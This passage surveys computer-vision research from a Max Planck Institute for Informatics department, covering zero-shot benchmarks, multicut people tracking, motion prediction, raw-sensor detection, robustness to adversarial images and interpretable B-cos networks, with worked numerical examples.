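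Other researchers soon adopted the new test categories. *A Generative Model For Zero Shot Learning Using Conditional Variational Autoencoders* (2017) reported 85.81% on the old animal split but called results on such splits inconclusive. *Progressive Ensemble Networks for Zero-Shot Recognition* (2018) also used the new categories, which were largely the department's own work. Yongqin Xian and Schiele worked in Saarbrücken, Akata held posts there and in Amsterdam, and Christoph Lampert, who joined for the longer version of the paper that introduced the categories, was at IST Austria.

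The correction was designed for networks trained on those 1,000 ImageNet categories. Newer models learn from far larger collections; CLIP, for example, was trained on 400 million image-text pairs, according to *Concept Aware Batch Sampling Improves Language Image Pretraining* (2026). Such a model has probably seen most of the test animals along with their names. Researchers can still use the benchmark to compare methods that keep to the old training data, but a high score from a web-trained model is weak evidence of zero-shot learning.

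### Tracking people and predicting traffic

Many early methods for tracking people looked for one path per person through a video, but detectors often produce several boxes for one person in a single frame. *Multi-Person Tracking by Multicut and Deep Matching* (Tang et al., 2016) instead clusters the boxes, using the graph clustering that Andres's group studied, with one cluster per person. A cluster can contain several boxes from the same frame, so the program does not have to discard any beforehand.

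The cost c of cutting a link e is positive if its two boxes probably show the same person and negative if they probably do not. The program sets y to 1 for a link it cuts and 0 for a link it keeps, so its task is to

minimise Σ cₑ yₑ

The cuts must be consistent. If A and B are the same person, and B and C are too, the program may not separate A from C. In an invented example, the link A–B has a weight of 3, B–C has a weight of 2, and A–C has a weight of −1 because the person has turned round and looks different. The program looks for the cuts with the lowest total weight. Putting C in its own cluster cuts two links, for a total of 2 − 1 = 1. Keeping all three together cuts none, for a total of 0. C's match with B therefore outweighs its apparent mismatch with A, and the program treats all three as one person.

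Methods of this kind won the Multi-Object Tracking Challenge in 2016 and 2017. A group outside the department then used the same formulation in *Multiple People Tracking Using Hierarchical Deep Tracklet Re-identification* (2018), joining boxes into short tracks and the short tracks into longer ones. *A Multi-cut Formulation for Joint Segmentation and Tracking of Multiple Objects* (2016) describes how the 2015 benchmark supplied boxes only after removing near-duplicates. This put the method at a disadvantage because its clustering can use near-duplicates, but it still improved on the best previous overall score.

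The department's later competition wins concerned traffic. In Waymo's motion prediction challenge, a program is given one second of movement and must predict where a road user will go over the next eight seconds, offering up to six paths with a confidence for each. Shaoshuai Shi, Li Jiang, Dai and Schiele won in 2022 with a neural network called Motion Transformer, and again in 2023 with its successor, MTR++. Their mean average precision, which rewards giving high confidence to paths close to the real one, was about 0.45 in 2022 and 0.46 in 2023, on a scale from 0 to 1. Both entries combined several models, so these scores overstate what a single network could do, and later entrants have scored higher.

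### Benchmarks from 2026

Two recent benchmarks have authors from the department, but other institutions led both. *RAWDet-7* (Fatima, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) is mainly the work of researchers at the University of Mannheim, with partners in Siegen. Keuper, who also works at Mannheim, is the only author with a post at the institute.

RAWDet-7 tests object detection on raw sensor data, before a camera turns it into a picture that looks good to people. It combines four older datasets into 24,864 training and 7,688 test images, with labels for seven kinds of object, such as cars and bicycles. It also simulates cheaper sensors that store only 4, 6 or 8 bits per value. Four bits allow 16 levels of brightness. Spacing these levels evenly loses most detail in dark areas, while a logarithmic scale gives dark areas more levels.

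With such a scale, detectors trained on 4-bit data did about as well as those trained on ordinary pictures. A large model that Fatima and colleagues did not retrain did worse on 4-bit data. Its mean average precision fell from 0.188 on ordinary pictures to 0.047 with even spacing and 0.135 with the best alternative. On 12-bit data, it did slightly better than on ordinary pictures.

Another model, Grounding DINO 1.5, produced the labels from the ordinary pictures, and the researchers kept those above a confidence threshold that they had chosen after inspecting a large sample. The labels could therefore omit objects that Grounding DINO 1.5 overlooks, and a detector that correctly finds those objects in the raw data would lose points.

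Unlike most benchmarks, *DataComp-VLM* (Farina, Udandarao and colleagues, 2026) lets participants choose the training data for a vision-language model and fixes the model sizes and the amount of training. Participants can draw on 160 datasets containing 6 trillion tokens, the small units into which such models divide text and images. The models have between 1 and 8 billion parameters and are evaluated on up to 52 existing benchmarks.

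Farina and colleagues found that the mixture of data mattered more than filtering out poor examples. Mixtures with many instructions and answers improved more with scale than those with many image captions. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on their best dataset averaged 63.6% accuracy on 33 tasks, 5.4 percentage points more than one trained on FineVision, previously the strongest open dataset. A different set of tasks might favour a different mixture.

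Schiele is 23rd of the 36 authors, and the first two hold posts in Tübingen, Trento and Cambridge. The institute lists the paper among its publications, but the paper is better evidence of the department's interest in vision-language models than of its leadership in the field. The project needed far more resources than a typical research group has. EuroHPC JU's *DataComp for Vision-Language Models (DCVLM)* records a grant of 82,500 node hours on the Leonardo supercomputer, for use between December 2025 and June 2026.

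## Experiments on robustness and interpretability

The benchmarks above mostly measure a model's accuracy on perception tasks. To study why models fail and what their outputs depend on, the department's researchers more often change one part of a model or its training and compare the results.

### How the stated priorities changed

The department's early idea about robustness came from its work on perception. On the department's web page, the Max Planck Institute for Informatics calls robustness "a notorious problem" and a major obstacle to industrial use. It hypothesizes that combining several features and sensors makes a system more robust in realistic surroundings. The web page *Research Groups* has the same passage under the department's old name, so the passage predates the renaming.

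By 2019 the department also studied deliberate misuse. That year the Max Planck Institute for Informatics gave privacy and security their own section, under Fritz and Schiele. Besides model stealing, they worked on adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a model get them wrong. They used game theory to study how attacks and defences affect each other. On privacy, they categorised the private information in photos, developed ways to remove it, and planned a "Visual Privacy Advisor" to help people apply their own privacy rules on social media. They also improved methods for recognising people in such photos to find out how much the photos reveal, although the same methods could help someone identify strangers.

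In 2019, Akata studied programs that explain their decisions in words. Existing training methods did little to stop these programs from mentioning parts of an object that were not in the image. She proposed tying each phrase to a place in the image. The US defence research agency DARPA funded this work through a team from Berkeley, Boston and Amsterdam.

In 2023 the Max Planck Institute for Informatics summarised three topics from Schiele's own group and put interpretability first, ahead of three-dimensional scenes and robustness. The group wrote that deep networks are used everywhere, but it is still hard to understand how they reach their decisions. In driving, health care and the courts, it argued, people need to ensure that "decisions are made for the right reasons". The group had tested post-hoc attribution methods, which estimate after training how much each part of an input contributed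 to the output. It had also begun to build interpretability into training, which makes such estimates unnecessary.

Interpretability comes first in the summary, but the group may not have spent most of its time on it. About 50 pages of the longer *Sixteenth Biennial Scientific Report* cover Schiele's group, including four on interpretability, five on robustness and nine on three-dimensional scenes.

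### Robustness to altered images

The standard defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training, in which the program attacks its own training images and learns from the altered versions. A known weakness is that, after a while, the error on attacked training images keeps falling while the error on attacked test images rises. David Stutz, Matthias Hein and Schiele looked for an explanation in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021).

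Training searches for weights w that make the error L(w) small. A solution, or "minimum", is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the error, and sharp if they raise it a lot. Stutz, Hein and Schiele measured the error on attacked images and defined average flatness as

average over random changes v of L(w + v) − L(w)

A low value means a flat minimum. For example, if two networks both have an error of 1.0, and random changes to the weights raise the first network's error to 1.1 and the second's to 3.0, their values are 0.1 and 2.0. The researchers recomputed the attack for the changed weights, because an attack on the old network might not work on the new one. They also measured the effect of the worst change they could find. They scaled the changes to the size of each layer's weights, because one can often multiply one layer's weights and divide the next layer's by the same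 number without affecting the output.

They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, using many variants of adversarial training. Networks that better resisted attacks on new images generally lay in flatter minima. Flatness also decreased during training as the test error on attacked images began to rise, so stopping early gave a flatter solution. The pattern held for methods as different as adding unlabelled images and penalising large weights.

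This is a correlation, and a third factor could produce both flatness and resistance. One variant trains against harmful changes to the weights and also improves resistance, which is some evidence that flatness itself helps. Still, the results come mainly from one small-image dataset and one family of attacks.

Keuper's group has studied aliasing. Many networks shrink their internal maps of an image by keeping only some of the values, which can turn a fine pattern into a coarse one that was never there, as when a striped shirt shimmers on television. According to the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, the group used its findings to design networks that resist attacks better. The group also published a dataset that relates the structure of networks to their robustness, so that other researchers can compare designs without training and attacking every network. Other experiments tested how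 adversarial training affects calibration, meaning whether a model that is 80% confident is right about 80% of the time, and how realistic lens errors affect a model. Like Dai's work on bad weather, the lens experiments deal with images that are degraded but not deliberately altered.

Improving one quality of an image classifier can leave others unchanged or make them worse. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), Robin Hesse, Doğukan Bağcı and colleagues compared 326 classifiers on nine qualities: accuracy, three kinds of robustness (to attacks, to damaged images and to unfamiliar kinds of image), calibration, equal treatment of classes, attention to the object over its background, reliance on shape over texture, and model size. Larger training sets and initial training on unlabelled images were both associated with better results on most of the qualities. Vision-language models treated classes more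 equally and were robust to unfamiliar kinds of image.

Hesse and colleagues also combined the nine qualities into one score, so a model's rank depends on the weight given to each quality, which users can adjust. Most of the models already existed and differed in several ways at once, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of training data, for example, from that of architecture. The study came mainly from the Technical University of Darmstadt, with Schiele as a co-author from Saarbrücken.

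### B-cos networks

Schiele's group led the work on B-cos networks. In an ordinary network, each unit multiplies its inputs x by its weights w and adds up the products. The result equals the length of x times the length of w times the cosine of the angle between them. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, fixed the length of w at one and raised the cosine to a power B, keeping its sign:

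output = ‖x‖ · |cos(x, w)|ᴮ · sign(cos(x, w))

For an input of length 10, two linear units with cosines of 0.9 and 0.3 output 9 and 3. With B = 2, the outputs are 8.1 and 0.9, so the better-matched unit's output is nine times the other's instead of three times. A unit reaches its maximum output, the length of the input, only if its weights point in exactly the same direction as the input. "Alignment" in the paper's full title refers to this match between weights and inputs, not to aligning AI with human aims.

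The formula can also be written as |cos|ᴮ⁻¹ times the ordinary weighted sum. In the example, 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. For a given input, the first factor is just a number, so the unit acts like a linear unit whose weights have been multiplied by 0.9. A whole layer is then a table of weights W₁(x), the next layer is another table W₂, and multiplying the tables gives a single one:

output = W₂(x) W₁(x) x = W(x) x

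Each input value's contribution is that value times the matching entry of W(x), and the contributions add up exactly to the output. W(x) changes from one image to the next, so the network can compute things that a linear model can't.

In a small invented network, the input is (3, 4), B is 2, and the first layer has two units with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). The cosines are 0.6 and 0.8, so the units output 5 × 0.36 = 1.8 and 5 × 0.64 = 3.2. The second layer has one unit with weights (0.8, 0.6). Its weighted sum is 3.36 and its cosine is 0.915, so the final output is 3.07. Multiplying the tables gives a combined weight of 0.439 for each input value. The first value contributes 3 × 0.439 = 1.32 and the second 4 × 0.439 = 1.76, which add up to 3.07 before rounding.

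Training makes the weights easier to interpret. To reduce its error, the network must give the correct class a high score, which it can do only if the weights in every layer match patterns in images of that class. When Böhle and colleagues drew W(x) as a picture, it often resembled the object. They also gave the network six colour values per pixel, the usual red, green and blue plus their inverses, because a black pixel would otherwise be all zeros and could never contribute.

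They converted four standard networks by replacing the linear units and removing other parts that would interfere with the summary, then trained the new versions from scratch on ImageNet.

| Network | Accuracy, standard version | Accuracy, B-cos version |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 69.0% | 69.6% |
| ResNet-34 | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.3% |
| InceptionNet | 77.3% | 75.4% |

Longer training with a better schedule raised the B-cos DenseNet to 74.4%, level with the standard one. The comparison isn't quite equal, because the standard network was a ready-made version that did not get the same extra training. B-cos networks also took up to 60% longer to train and run than standard networks of the same size. Some trade-off between accuracy and interpretability remained. On CIFAR-10, raising B from 1.25 to 2.5 lowered accuracy from 93.8% to 92.4% but made the explanations better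 at locating objects.

Böhle and colleagues tested the explanations on 500 grids, each made of nine images from different classes. For each class in a grid, they measured the share of positive contribution that came from the image of that class. An explanation that spread its contributions evenly would score one ninth, or about 11%. The B-cos explanations scored close to the maximum and outperformed every post-hoc method tested, whether that method was applied to B-cos networks or standard ones.

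The grid test is fairly easy in one respect, because the researchers built it from images the networks had classified correctly and with the most confidence. It also measures only whether an explanation points to the right image, so an explanation could get a perfect score while highlighting the wrong part of the object in that image.

### Whether exact explanations are useful

An exact summary of a computation may still be hard for a person to understand or use. Böhle and colleagues acknowledge that many ordinary networks can also be reduced to one linear map for each input, and that people generally find these maps unintelligible. They argue that B-cos training produces maps that look like the relevant objects. Their evidence is the localisation scores and their own inspection of individual units, some of which responded to wheels, faces or eyes. Several units responded to watermarks, which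 a developer would want to know, because a network can use watermarks to guess the class if they appear mainly in photos of certain classes. But neither the scores nor the inspection shows whether the explanations help other people predict a model's mistakes better or correct them faster.

The summary is exact for the image as it is, but changing the image also changes W(x). The largest contribution may therefore not come from the part of the image whose removal would change the output most. In the tiny network above, the second value contributed more than the first, 1.76 against 1.32, but removing the first has the larger effect. Setting the first value to zero lowers the output from 3.07 to 1.44, while setting the second to zero lowers it to 1.92.

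### Converting existing models

The first B-cos networks were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) extended the method to transformers, which divide an image into patches and compute how the patches relate to each other. These networks still had to be trained from scratch, which was a problem because the best vision models learn from billions of images. *B-cosification* (2024) starts from a trained network, changes its units and trains it a little further. The converted networks were about as interpretable as B-cos networks trained from scratch and often more accurate. The researchers also converted a version of CLIP. *B-cos LM* (2025), whose first author is at Saarland University, applies the idea to language models, with money from the research training group on neuroexplicit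 models.

Conversion worked less well for vision transformers. Maser, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *Align Once to Explain*, addressed this by using the original model as a teacher. They make a B-cos copy and show both models the same unlabelled images. The copy learns to produce internal features that point in the same direction as the teacher's, both at the end of the network and at three depths within it. The training loss for each pair of features is

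1 − cos(copy's features, teacher's features)

which is zero when the directions match. After this one round of training, other researchers can use the copy for different tasks without converting it again.

A copy of Google's SigLIP2, trained on about 3 million images, reached 83.67% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 84.24% for the original, which was trained on about 10 billion. Across several sizes of SigLIP2 and Meta's DINOv3, the best copies lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. Their explanations scored 16 to 30 points higher on the grid test than post-hoc explanations of the original models. For an older vision transformer, the method was 9.2 percentage points more accurate than the earlier conversion.

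All four authors work at the institute, and Schiele is listed last. The results make B-cos networks much more practical, since conversion now takes a tiny amount of compute compared with training a large model. However, the explanations apply to the converted copy. Two models can produce similar features for different reasons, so a company can't use the copy's explanations to account for the original model and would need to switch to the copy to benefit from them.

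### Circuits and individual neurons

Two projects from 2026 study the internals of ordinary networks instead of replacing their units. The first concerns circuits, the parts of a network that are enough to produce a certain behaviour, such as recognising crocodiles. A common way to find a circuit is to run example images through the network, score the neurons and keep the highest-scoring ones. Swapping a few images can change the circuit, so it may reflect those particular images more than crocodiles in general.

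Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, run such a method 1,000 times and randomly delete some of the examples each time. They keep a neuron if the method selects it in nearly all runs, and leave it out if it is usually rejected or if the runs disagree. If p is the chance of deleting each example and τ is the required level of agreement, the decisions stay the same after any r additions, removals or replacements, where

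r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

The main image experiments used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95. These values give 1.17, so r is 1, and the guarantee covers a change to a single example image with 99.9% confidence. Larger sets of examples allow more deletion, and r reached 59 in some experiments.

| Test images (ResNet-101) | Whole network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% |
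| Objects in unfamiliar conditions (OOD-CV) | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| Images chosen to be difficult (ImageNet-A) | 7% | 60% | 94% |

On ImageNet, the certified circuits used 34% of the network's components, compared with 70% for the ordinary ones. The neurons removed from the circuit for digital watches often responded to hands and wrists, which appear in many photos of watches but aren't part of the watch. On three tasks in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, certified circuits matched the accuracy of ordinary ones while using 38% to 75% fewer connections.

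Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to every image would score 100%. This helps explain how a circuit can score higher than the full network, and it means that the 94% on difficult images is not the accuracy of a usable classifier. The guarantee also covers only stability. If the underlying method selects the same irrelevant neuron every time, the certificate will include it.

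Alaa Anani works at both the institute and CISPA. Schiele and Fritz are co-authors, and Fischer is the last author, a position usually held by the senior researcher. The project combines Fischer's work on explanation and the department's older work with Fritz on security. The technique of certifying a result by randomly changing the input comes from the security work.

The second project deals with neurons that respond to several unrelated things, such as dogs, violins and oceans. Researchers often separate these meanings with a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that learns to rebuild a layer's activity from a larger set of simpler features. The rebuilt activity is only approximate, so using it can change the model's output. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by splitting the neuron itself. The method is also called ELUDe, and the institute lists the paper as *Interpretability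 Without Tradeoffs*.

The program first collects the image regions that activate the neuron most strongly. For each region, it multiplies the activity of every unit in the previous layer by its weight, which gives that unit's exact contribution. It then groups regions with similar contributions, on the assumption that dogs and oceans activate the neuron through different units. Each group gets its own smaller neuron, or subunit. If a unit matters mainly for oceans, the ocean subunit receives all of that unit's weight. If no group clearly dominates, the program divides the weight equally, so a weight of 0.6 shared by three subunits becomes 0.2 for each. Since the parts always add up to the original weight, the subunits' outputs add up to the original neuron's, and the model's predictions do not change.

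Bağcı and colleagues found that the subunits were at least competitive with those of other methods at responding consistently to one kind of thing. They tested several models, including Meta's DINOv2, and also used the subunits to steer a vision-language model's output. The subunits add up exactly, but each may still have more than one meaning. The grouping will miss any meaning that does not appear in the images supplied, and sharing weights equally can leave the subunits overlapping. Bağcı, Fischer, Schiele and the last author, Hesse, all work at the institute, which led this study but not the comparison of 326 models.
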